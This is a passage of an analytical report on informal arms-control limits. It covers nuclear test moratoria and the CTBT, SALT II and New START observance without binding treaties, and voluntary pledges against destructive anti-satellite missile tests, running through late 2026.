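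But the analysts called these preparations contingent and thought the decision to test was probably made in late July. They thought Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first that spring and take the blame, which looked unlikely by July or August. The Western powers were also holding firm in the crisis over Berlin, and a test series was a way to frighten them. The analysts were writing within a week of the first explosion and had no access to the Soviet deliberations, so their date for the decision could be wrong. Still, their account fits poorly with the idea that Moscow accepted the 1958 halt as a trick to gain time.

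The United States was more prepared to resume underground tests than atmospheric ones. The State Department's *August 1961*, a list of declassified documents, shows that the White House asked for a standby test plan on August 8, three weeks before the Soviet announcement. Kennedy ordered underground tests on September 5, and they began in the middle of the month. For atmospheric tests, the Pentagon was still seeking approval for a full program in October, according to the State Department's *October 1961*, and Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was still reviewing the technical side of testing at different sites. Atmospheric testing did not begin until the spring of 1962. Part of the delay was political, since Kennedy was also facing international opposition to testing.

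More readiness would have shortened the American delay, but it probably would not have kept the Soviet Union from testing. According to the State Department report, US intelligence had estimated in 1957 that if the Soviets badly needed to test and the risk of detection was high, they would probably denounce a moratorium openly and blame the West. The Soviets did much the same in 1961, giving two days' notice. Good monitoring can deter secret tests, but it does little to stop a state from openly leaving a moratorium.

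The Soviet breakout brought technical gains. American scientists who studied the explosions found some designs that had no US counterpart. Soviet warheads weighing about 1,000 pounds or more had as much yield for their weight as the best the United States could build from its 1958 tests. These gains did not immediately change the military balance, because a new design takes years to become a deployed weapon.

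### How the failure led to the partial ban

After 1961, few officials in Washington wanted to rely on another unverified promise. Seaborg wrote to the secretary of state that October to oppose a new "uncontrolled moratorium." The alternative was a treaty with inspections, but the negotiators never agreed on how many. The Americans started at 20 a year and came down to between eight and ten, though Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three at most. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was in "a relatively weak position."

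Other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, so banning them did not raise the same problem. Within days of the Soviet resumption, the United States and Britain had proposed ending atmospheric tests alone. Khrushchev rejected a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. After the Cuban missile crisis and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy that June, the three powers agreed on one in a few weeks. The treaty they signed on August 5, 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

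The partial ban was legally binding, but it worked like a floor. It removed most of the fallout but let competition in warhead design continue underground. Burr and Montford conclude that it even helped the superpowers develop their weapons by making underground tests routine. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty only after the White House met their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring. The treaty benefited public health, but it also removed much of the public pressure that might have ended testing altogether.

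### The halt since the early 1990s

The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, and Russia has not openly tested since. The United States last tested in September 1992. France paused, tested again in 1995 and stopped in January 1996. China's last acknowledged test was in July 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998. North Korea has tested six times, most recently in 2017. By early 2026, according to a nuclear expert quoted by NPR, the world had gone longer without a nuclear test than at any time since the first one in 1945.

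Governments meant to turn this halt into law with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. The Geneva negotiations required a consensus and ended without one in August 1996, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026). Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on September 10. The treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate voted it down in 1999. Elsewhere it has nearly universal support. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) counts 188 signatures, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) counts 179 ratifications.

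The analyst Richard Weitz calls the result "informal unilateral, but reciprocal, moratoria." The signatures still matter, since US officials describe a Chinese test as a breach of China's obligations as a signatory, even though neither country has ratified the treaty.

Unlike the moratorium of 1958, the present halt has a working international monitoring network, run by the CTBTO. According to KNDC, Kazakhstan's national data center, 307 of the 337 planned facilities are certified. The network detects seismic waves in the ground, sound waves in the ocean and very low-frequency sound in the air, and it samples the air for radioactive particles. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) puts its detection limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield. The network detected all six North Korean tests. Inspectors could investigate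 smaller events on site, but only once the treaty is in force.

Abstaining from tests has also become easier. The United States maintains its warheads through stockpile stewardship: computer simulations, laser experiments and subcritical tests, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. According to CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition, Senator Jack Reed said at a hearing in May 2026 that the directors of the weapons laboratories had certified for 25 years in a row that the country had no technical need to test. The 1958 panel had feared that the laboratories would decay during a long halt, especially if their staff came to believe it was permanent. The United States funded stewardship partly to keep laboratory scientists employed.

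These substitutes work best for a country that has already tested a lot. The United States carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions and China only 45, so American scientists have far more data to compare with their simulations. *Experts* (Losey 2025) reports that specialists expected renewed American testing to backfire for this reason, because other countries would test too and could catch up. The halt therefore protects an American lead. A state in China's position gains more from each new test than a state that has already carried out a thousand, so it has a stronger reason to cheat.

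### Threats to resume, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT but remained a signatory. It said that it was matching the United States, which had never ratified the treaty, and that it would not test unless the United States did. The treaty was not in force, so the withdrawal changed little legally, but it made Russia's halt in testing explicitly dependent on the American one.

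Trump further strained the moratorium on October 30, 2025, when he announced an order to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He addressed it to the Department of War, but Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy does the testing. Some listeners expected underground explosions, while others expected flights of missiles without warheads. Statements by the vice president and the defense secretary didn't settle which he meant. Trump soon justified the order in a television interview, quoted by TWZ, by saying that Russia and China test "and we're gonna test also." Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia also threatened to resume testing, and that both Russia and China denied testing.

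On February 6, 2026, the day after New START expired, a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, made the first specific charge, saying that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on June 22, 2020, and was preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the test ban treaty. DiNanno said China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock. China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless and a pretext for American tests.

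The monitoring data could not settle the dispute. Floyd first said that the network had detected nothing on that date with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion. On February 17, Floyd (2026) added that it had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The statements are compatible, since both events were far below the 500-tonne limit. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) sets them side by side, however, and a casual reader could take the second as a retreat from the first. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal consistent with either an explosion or an earthquake and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. US officials were more confident. One told reporters that comparison with past explosions and earthquakes made an explosion probable, according to the Star Tribune.

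Liang cites a 2012 National Academies of Sciences report which found that decoupling a test in a cavity in rock, as at China's Lop Nur test site, could cut its apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. The report also warned that a tester could not reliably predict how well the cavity would work. On September 30, 2026, the US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026), set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick 2026) links the experiment to the accusations against China.

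No major power had openly resumed explosive testing by early December 2026. The Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, said in October that no state was openly violating the treaty and that nobody had independently confirmed the American charges. But the United States had not ruled out an explosive test. When a senator asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright in May to do so, Wright said the decision was the president's.

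### What counts as a test

The CTBT does not define a nuclear explosion. According to Liang, its negotiators all understood the ban to cover any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical (growing) chain reaction, however small the yield. The treaty allows subcritical experiments but bans hydronuclear experiments, which barely become supercritical and release very little nuclear energy.

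During the first moratorium, the line between permitted experiments and banned tests was much vaguer. Eisenhower's 1959 statement reserved the right to "laboratory-type experimentation." On August 7, 1961, while the moratorium was still in effect, Kennedy approved raising such experiments "to one ton." If this refers to nuclear yield, as seems likely, he authorized work that his successors would call a banned test. Kennedy presumably did not think he was breaking the moratorium, but a Soviet official who learned of the decision could reasonably have thought he was.

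This uncertainty is especially harmful to a moratorium, because suspicion alone can end a limit that depends on reciprocity. A treaty in force can provide for inspections and give its members a forum for disputes about definitions. Under a voluntary halt, each government decides for itself whether another has broken the limit and how to respond. Under Trump's phrase "on an equal basis", if Washington believes that China runs small supercritical tests, it can run some of its own and call them equal. China, which denies having tested, would see the US tests as the first breach in 30 years. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a US official, Christopher Yeaw, left the extent of any reciprocal testing up to the president.

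A higher threshold would be easier to check. If states banned only explosions above 500 tons, the existing network could catch most violations, at least those without a decoupling cavity. The 1960 negotiators had a similar threshold in mind for their treaty. But the 2012 National Academies report found that even tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, and that tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve warhead designs. A checkable threshold would therefore permit some of the weapons development that a test ban is meant to prevent. The CTBT's negotiators chose zero, which rules out all useful tests but includes a range of yields in which nobody can prove a violation or clear a state of one. Weapons designers learn fairly little from tests near the bottom of that range, so suspicion about such tests may damage the halt more than the tests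 themselves.

More openness at the test sites would narrow the gap. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. In 2005, outside experts proposed voluntary transparency measures at test sites, but some governments dismissed the idea as premature. In October 2026, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that the two countries were discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities, an idea China had raised first. *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), an account of the same report by the Chinese news site 观察者网, adds that the informal talks touched on test sites. The two governments could arrange such visits without waiting for the US Senate or for the other states whose ratification the treaty still needs.

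## Warhead limits kept without a binding treaty: SALT II and New START

Halting tests does not limit how many warheads a country can deploy. Washington and Moscow have relied for that on treaties limiting strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers that each could use against the other's territory. They have sometimes kept to these limits without a binding treaty. When the first agreement on strategic missiles, part of SALT I, expired in October 1977, both governments said they would continue to observe it while they negotiated a successor. They then kept to most of that successor, SALT II, for about seven years, although it never entered into force. After Russia suspended New START in February 2023, both governments again said they were keeping to the treaty's numerical limits. Since New START expired in February 2026, only Russia has promised to keep to them.

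### SALT II, 1979 to 1986

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. The treaty allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Within that total, no more than 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. At most 1,200 could be launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, and at most 820 of those could be for land-based missiles. Each side could also introduce only one new type of intercontinental missile.

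SALT II had no ceiling on total warheads. Satellites could see silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, so the negotiators counted launchers. If a side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher.

SALT II was already in trouble in the US Senate when Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, which never took place. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), an analysis of New START's expiry, uses this episode to show that the two countries never fully separated arms control from their other disputes. Carter nevertheless said that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did. Reagan criticized the treaty but kept the policy of not undercutting it, partly because the Soviet Union seemed better placed to expand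 its arsenal. Its largest missile, the SS-18, could have carried many more warheads than the ten that SALT II allowed.

Informal observance froze the two forces but did not cut them. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers when it signed, so the 2,250 ceiling would have forced it to remove about 250. It did not make that cut because the treaty never entered into force. A government that promises not to undercut a treaty is mostly promising not to add weapons, and it can easily ignore the required reductions. In one exception, in 1985, Reagan had the navy dismantle an older missile submarine when a new Trident submarine was about to push the United States past a separate ceiling of 1,200.

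By then, American officials were accusing the Soviet Union of breaking its commitment to observe SALT II. It had deployed the SS-25, a mobile missile that Washington called a second new type. Moscow said it was a modernized version of the old SS-13, which the treaty allowed if the missile's size and payload changed by no more than 5 percent. The Soviet Union also encrypted much of the data that its missiles radioed to the ground during flight tests. SALT II banned encryption only where it impeded verification. When Soviet officials asked which data the Americans needed, the Americans refused to say because the answer would have revealed what US intelligence could intercept.

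SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if it had been ratified. In May 1986, Reagan announced that future decisions about US forces would depend on the Soviet threat and not on the SALT limits. That November, the air force put into service its 131st bomber equipped with cruise missiles, which took the United States just over the 1,320 ceiling. The Soviet Union protested but said it would keep to the limits for the time being. Neither country rushed to deploy more weapons, which suggests that budgets and production schedules had limited the totals at least as much as the promise had. In 1991, the two countries signed START I, a binding treaty that cut their strategic forces.

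### New START's ceilings and inspections

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, limited warheads directly. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, list its ceilings:

- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not

The last ceiling guarded against breakout by keeping either side from holding large numbers of spare launchers. Each bomber counted as one warhead, no matter how many weapons it could carry.

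A limit on warheads was practical because inspectors could count them. New START was the first treaty to let inspectors arrive at short notice and have the host show how many warheads a particular missile carried. The two governments also exchanged data on their forces and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that they completed 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications before the suspension. Both met the limits by the February 2018 deadline. In 2021, Biden and Putin extended the treaty to February 2026, the only extension it allowed.

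Inspections under New START stopped long before the treaty ended. The United States and Russia agreed to halt them in 2020 because of COVID-19. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but Russia refused. In February 2023, Putin suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. According to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet by the US nuclear security nonprofit NTI, Russia stopped sending data and attending the treaty's consultative commission but pledged to stay within the central limits. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors.

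### Three years without inspections

From February 2023 to February 2026, both governments said they were keeping to New START's limits, including the warhead limit of 1,550, but they disagreed about whether Russia was obliged to. Washington called Russia's suspension of the treaty unlawful because the treaty had no provision for it, and held that Russia was still legally bound. The Russian Foreign Ministry, in *Expiration of the Russia-US New START Treaty* (2026), describes Russia's observance as voluntary and says that the United States had announced it would do the same.

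Without inspectors, each side had to monitor the other with satellites and other intelligence, which could rule out a large buildup but could not give an exact warhead count. In January 2025, the State Department said it had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. It added that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. Because of this possible excess, and because Russia was withholding data, the department could not certify that Russia had complied. Its earlier reports had reached the same conclusion about the warhead limit.

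Russia could have slightly exceeded the limit without deciding to cheat. In its last declaration, for September 2022, it reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. A submarine of its newest class has 16 missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues assume four warheads on each in their table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). One such submarine returning from maintenance with loaded missiles could therefore add 64 warheads until Russia removed some elsewhere. It is not publicly known whether anything like this happened. A notification could have explained the change if the treaty had been working normally, but without one, American analysts had to report a possible violation that they could neither prove nor rule out.

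Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START negotiations, was more confident. At a hearing two days before the treaty expired, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment* (2026), she said that US intelligence had been able to confirm Russia's deployments and that "essential predictability" remained. She was right about the scale of the force, but the State Department's more cautious wording is a better guide on the precise ceiling.

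### The offer of another year

On September 22, 2025, Putin said that Russia would observe New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States "acts in a similar spirit." The offer did not include inspections. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but in an interview published in January he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires," and promised a better one. On February 4, 2026, the day before the treaty expired, the Russian Foreign Ministry said it had received no formal reply. It concluded that neither side was bound any longer, even by the parallel declarations of 2023, but promised to act responsibly.

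An informal deal to keep observing New START's limits seemed possible for a few hours on February 5, when Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi had moved closer to one. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang 2026) describes the idea as a six-month understanding along with new arms control talks. A Kremlin spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not, and neither president had approved a deal. Trump wrote the same day that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty.

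Asked on February 17 whether the two sides were quietly keeping the limits, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw answered, "I know of no such agreement," according to RFE/RL's *New START*. He added that the treaty no longer bound the United States and that future force levels were up to the president and the Pentagon. By his account, the United States had not promised to keep the limits, but he did not say that it would deploy more warheads.

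Russia had partly restored its own promise on February 11, when Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He also said he had reason to think that Washington was in no hurry to exceed them. This left a unilateral moratorium on exceeding the old limits, whereas under SALT II both sides had made matching public promises.

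### What each side has deployed since

Neither government has published a count since New START expired. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that analysts now have to rely on estimates. The table compares the last official counts with the estimates that Kristensen and colleagues made for the United States in February 2026 and for Russia in March (*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*).

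| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Last official count, by treaty rules | 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers (March 2023) | 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers (September 2022) |
| Estimated warheads on missiles, early 2026 | 1,370 | 1,596 |
| Estimated weapons at home bomber bases, early 2026 | 300 | 200 |

The United States was well under the limit of 1,550 warheads by the treaty's rule of counting one per deployed bomber. Russia's position is less clear. Its missiles alone put it 46 warheads over the limit, and counting one for each of its roughly 54 operational bombers would put it about 100 over. Kristensen and colleagues still judge that Russia "appears to remain below the limits," but stress how uncertain the figures are.

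The estimate in *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* also partly assumes compliance, so it is not independent evidence of it. It counts five warheads on each SS-18, which can carry ten, and four on each submarine-launched Bulava, which can carry six, because it assumes Russia reduced the loads to meet the treaty limit. Outsiders could easily miss Russia putting some of those warheads back, but they would be much more likely to notice new silos or submarines.

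Evidence from later in the year is thin. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* still reported Russian officials saying they would keep the limits. On the American side, the clearest indicator is the missile tubes on the 14 Ohio-class submarines. The navy disabled four of the 24 tubes on each boat to comply with New START, and in 2025 Congress provided $62 million to convert them back after March 1, 2026. That October, a naval officer still counted 20 working tubes on each boat (Howard 2026, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*). Thus, by early December there was no public sign that either country had made a large addition to its deployed force, though a modest one on existing missiles could have gone unseen.

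### Was the promise worth making?

Supporters of Putin's offer mainly wanted time to negotiate a new agreement. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, argued that both countries should honor the old limits during the negotiations, which could take months or years. New START took nearly a year to negotiate and another eight months in the Senate, and it was simpler than the treaty Trump wants. Keeping the limits for a single year would probably not have allowed enough time, but it would have given the negotiators a fixed starting point.

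They also valued predictability. Gottemoeller told the senators that a government unsure of its rival's forces may spend more on nuclear weapons than it needs to. She did not want the United States to face a Chinese buildup and a rapid Russian one at once, and she argued that another year within the limits would not interfere with American preparations to add warheads later. The time needed to add warheads supports her argument. The air force could arm bombers within days or weeks, but loading more warheads onto submarines would take many months, because each boat has to return to port, and refitting the land-based missiles would take even longer.

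Her warning that Russia could sprint ahead is harder to support. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could add up to 400 on land and, realistically, 400 to 500 at sea. Both could load hundreds more weapons onto bombers. Russia's active production lines for new warheads and missiles would matter in a long race, but the United States would not obviously fall behind in the first year or two. Each country would face more warheads than before, which gives both a reason to want the limit.

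Opponents replied that the limit covered the United States and Russia but not China. The Pentagon puts China's stockpile in the low 600s and expects it to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030, and Gottemoeller cited a forecast of about 1,500 by 2035. Charles Richard, a retired admiral who once commanded US nuclear forces, told the Senate that the United States should start adding warheads to its land-based missiles and reopening the missile tubes on its submarines "now not a year from now." *No Extension of the New START Treaty* (Schneider, 2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno of the State Department, who called the limits "no longer relevant in 2026" because another nuclear power was expanding so fast.

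China's growth is a good reason not to accept the old ceiling indefinitely, but a weak reason to refuse it for one year. The United States has a stockpile of about 3,700 warheads. By its last official count, it could have deployed 131 more warheads within the limit, and it could have deployed more bombs and cruise missiles at its bomber bases without counting them toward the limit. The greater danger was that one year would turn into several, as happened with SALT II, and that the United States would still be limiting its forces under a temporary promise while China caught up.

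Timothy Morrison, a former Trump adviser, feared a loss of leverage. New START covered about 92 percent of American nuclear weapons but only 45 percent of Russia's, he told the senators, because it left out Russia's large stock of shorter-range ones. Russia wanted the American force to stay capped. If Washington agreed to that without getting anything in return, Moscow would have less reason to discuss its shorter-range weapons. So far, Washington's refusal has not led to talks. Kommersant reported in August that there was no dialogue, and in October Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov told RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, that he saw no preconditions for one. But this isn't a fair test of Morrison's argument because, as far as anyone can tell, the United States has stayed within the limits anyway, giving Russia most of what it wanted without requiring a concession.

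The objection about verification is stronger. Richard opposed even a one-year extension unless inspections resumed. Intelligence could probably detect a buildup of several hundred warheads, which would matter militarily, but it had already failed to settle whether Russia was slightly over the limit in 2024. Its accuracy will fall as the last exchanged data grow older. Repeated suspicions of small violations could also do political damage, as the SS-25 did to SALT II. Albertson (2026), a former US official, therefore argues in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t* for a binding treaty that puts inspections and data exchange first, with higher ceilings or none, so that the United States could respond to China. The informal cap instead kept the ceilings without the inspections.

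But refusing Putin's offer did not bring the inspectors back. In 2010, the general then in charge of US strategic forces warned that without New START, Russia would be unconstrained and the United States would have no insight into its forces, "the worst of both possible worlds." The United States would have given up little by making a matching promise for one year, and Russia would have had a somewhat stronger reason to stay within the limits. On balance, the promise would have been worth making, with a fixed end date and a public statement that the United States would not renew it without inspections. That condition would have answered much of Richard's objection and kept some of Morrison's leverage.

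### The Shenzhen declaration

On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit, and issued a joint declaration promising to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed that sentence in 1985, and the five recognized nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

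Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration contains no steps toward limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks. It does not restore the New START ceilings, mention inspections, or set a date for the dialogue. Putin said afterward that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump's remark that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good also commits neither government to a specific limit. The nuclear promise is a political commitment to talk, and it is too vague to count as a floor. A government could break it only by refusing to meet, and because no date is set, it could present a refusal as a delay.

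Xi's statement in Shenzhen could still lead to negotiations. China has long said that it will not negotiate over its arsenal until the United States and Russia make deep cuts in theirs, and Arms Control Today points out that the statement left this condition out. Xi may have done so out of courtesy to his guests. On the morning of the meeting, Trump told Fox News that China was willing to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which sounds like the old condition with a specific number added.

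Russia lowered expectations the next day, when Kommersant quoted Ryabkov as saying there were no grounds to expect formal nuclear talks, whether with the United States alone or with China as well. Putin's original offer covered only the year to February 2027, after which Russia was to consider whether to keep observing the limits.

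## Pledges not to test weapons that destroy satellites

A test that destroys a satellite with a missile is almost impossible to hide because radars on the ground can track the debris, whereas satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out such tests, and 37 other countries had made the same pledge by January 2025. Russia, China and India, the only other countries to have destroyed satellites with missiles, have not joined. Nobody has reported a destructive test since Russia's in November 2021. The pledge may not explain much of this pause, since the United States had not destroyed a satellite for fourteen years when it made the promise and had little use for another test.

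### Why the debris threatens the tester too

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile climbs toward its target without going into orbit. High above the atmosphere, it releases a kill vehicle that uses its own sensors to steer into the satellite's path. The vehicle needs no explosive because a satellite in low orbit travels at more than seven kilometers a second, fast enough for the collision to shatter both objects. Many of the fragments stay in orbit. Because they fly off at slightly different speeds, they soon spread around the whole orbit and into the altitudes above and below it.

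More than 1.2 million fragments larger than one centimeter, from all causes, are now in orbit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*. Any of them could wreck a satellite. How long a fragment stays up depends mostly on its altitude. At 250 kilometers, thin air drags most debris down within weeks or months, while at 800 kilometers debris can stay up for decades.

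Debris from an anti-satellite test can hit the tester's own satellites, while an underground nuclear test does the tester no comparable harm. When Russia destroyed one of its old satellites in 2021, the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their capsules. A government that relies on satellites therefore has a selfish reason not to test, whatever its rivals do. That reason is weaker for a country with few satellites, such as North Korea or Iran.

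### The moratorium of 1983 and the American test of 1985

The first American anti-satellite weapons were converted missile defenses. Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) records that a modified Zeus missile intercepted a rocket stage in orbit in May 1963. The Soviet Union built a weapon that went into orbit, approached its target and exploded. It tested this weapon on and off from 1968 to 1982. In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told visiting American senators that his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space, as long as other countries also refrained.

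The offer suited Moscow, which already had a tested weapon, while the US Air Force was still developing a missile to launch from an F-15 fighter. Reagan's officials objected on those grounds and doubted that anyone could verify a ban. Congress was more receptive and allowed tests against targets in space only if the president certified that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate limits. Reagan gave that certification in August 1985. On September 13, an F-15 pilot fired a missile that destroyed Solwind, an aging American research satellite about 555 kilometers up. The collision produced some 285 trackable pieces, and the last took more than fifteen years to fall.

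Moscow had warned that such a test would free it from its promise, but it did not resume attacking targets in orbit. Later in 1985, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, Congress barred American tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union conducted none. The next year, Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. The ban stayed, and the air force gave up the missile in 1988.

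The two governments never agreed on this limit. Congress made it reciprocal by banning American tests for as long as the Soviet Union kept to its own moratorium. Because of the limit, the air force lost a weapon that it wanted to go on testing and that the president wanted to keep.

### Four satellites destroyed, 2007 to 2021

After a pause of about a decade, testing resumed with China in 2005, according to Arms Control Association's *Breaking the Impasse Over Security in Space*, which counts 80 anti-satellite tests of all kinds between 1959 and 2022. Most destroyed nothing. A country can fly the missile past a satellite, aim it at an empty point in space or use it against a ballistic missile, and learn a good deal without breaking anything in orbit. Since 2007, four missiles have hit satellites:

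| | Approximate altitude | Trackable debris |
|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 865 km | more than 3,500 pieces |
| United States, February 2008 | 250 km | about 175 |
| India, March 2019 | 280 km | about 130 |
| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | more than 1,800 |

The Chinese test created by far the most debris. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a 2025 briefing for the US government, says that more than 2,500 fragments from the test were still in orbit 18 years later. The foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all tests by the four countries, of which 2,773 remain in orbit. The Russian test created less debris, but closer to the altitude of the space station, which had to move to avoid a piece in June 2022. Russia's foreign ministry said the debris posed no threat.

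The American interception of 2008 is harder to classify. A navy cruiser used an SM-3, a missile defense interceptor, to destroy a disabled US spy satellite that was about to fall to Earth. The government said it was protecting people on the ground from the satellite's toxic fuel, and it never called the shot a test. Still, the interception showed that a weapon already in the fleet could destroy satellites.

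The United States and India hit satellites in very low orbits, and nearly all the debris was gone within about three years. A country can avoid most of the harm to itself by testing at low altitude, so self-interest is a stronger argument against high-altitude tests than against testing in general. The Space Review's *The case for a kinetic anti-satellite test ban* proposes a binding US-China treaty that would ban only high-altitude tests.

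### What the United States promised in 2022

On April 18, 2022, five months after the Russian test, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American pledge "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing" (The White House, *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space*, 2022). The American government hoped to make this an international norm and asked other countries to join. The pledge had no end date and did not depend on what Russia or China did. The announcement criticized the Chinese and Russian tests but did not mention the American or Indian ones.

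Two officials explained the wording that week at a think-tank event, recorded in CSIS's *Tracking Developments in Counterspace Weapons*. John Hill of the Pentagon said that "destructive" meant breaking up a satellite in orbit, a definition borrowed from an international committee on space debris. The drafters avoided a ban on "harmful" debris because Russia was already claiming that its debris was harmless. Hill also said "We're not disarming," and the drafters took care to protect the development, testing and use of missile defenses.

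Under the pledge, the United States can still develop, build and deploy the missiles, test them without hitting a satellite, and fire them at an enemy's satellites in a war. It can also jam satellites, hack them, blind them with lasers or attack them with weapons in orbit. At the event, Eric Desautels of the State Department acknowledged that the pledge does not cover weapons in orbit but wanted to deal with the most pressing threat first.

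The pledge is an informal cap in this report's terms because it restricts tests that could improve a weapon. Hill preferred to call it a limit on behavior, with some justification. Designers can learn from other tests most of what they would learn from a destructive one, so the pledge does more to prevent debris than to limit the weapon's development and is therefore close to a floor.

Canada joined in May 2022, and the European Union's members followed as a group in June 2023. On December 7, 2022, the UN General Assembly adopted *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), a resolution that calls on all states to make the same commitment and describes it as "an urgent, initial measure." The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia, China, Iran, Syria, Cuba and four others voted against it, and India abstained. The resolution is not legally binding.

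Far more countries voted for the resolution than have made the pledge. *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi 2023), a study based on official statements and interviews with diplomats and experts, found that many developing countries lacked the legal and technical expertise to judge what a pledge would commit them to. Most of the countries that did make the pledge had no anti-satellite missiles of this kind to test.

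### The Russian and Chinese objection

At the UN, Russia complained that under the pledge "certain states won't have a shield while others still have a sword." On this view, the United States had shown that its weapon worked and now wanted to stop others from doing the same. China called the pledge a way of seeking military advantage under the pretext of arms control.

The complaint is fair from Iran, which also made it, but weak from Russia and China, which had both destroyed satellites with their own missiles. The American and Russian positions were reversed in 1983, when the Soviet Union offered to stop testing after its weapon worked and the Americans thought the offer was a trick.

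A Chinese expert whom Sooi interviewed raised another version of the objection. The expert said that countries that already have the weapon have no technical reason to test it again, but that a government under severe threat might destroy one of its own satellites to show determination. The pledge would rule out that option. The Federation of American Scientists thinks such a signal would work badly, since the debris would threaten every country's satellites and rivals already know what the missiles can do. A frightened government might not weigh those drawbacks calmly. But the expert also said that a state fighting for survival would consider using these missiles regardless of what it had signed. If so, a voluntary pledge would do little to limit its options.

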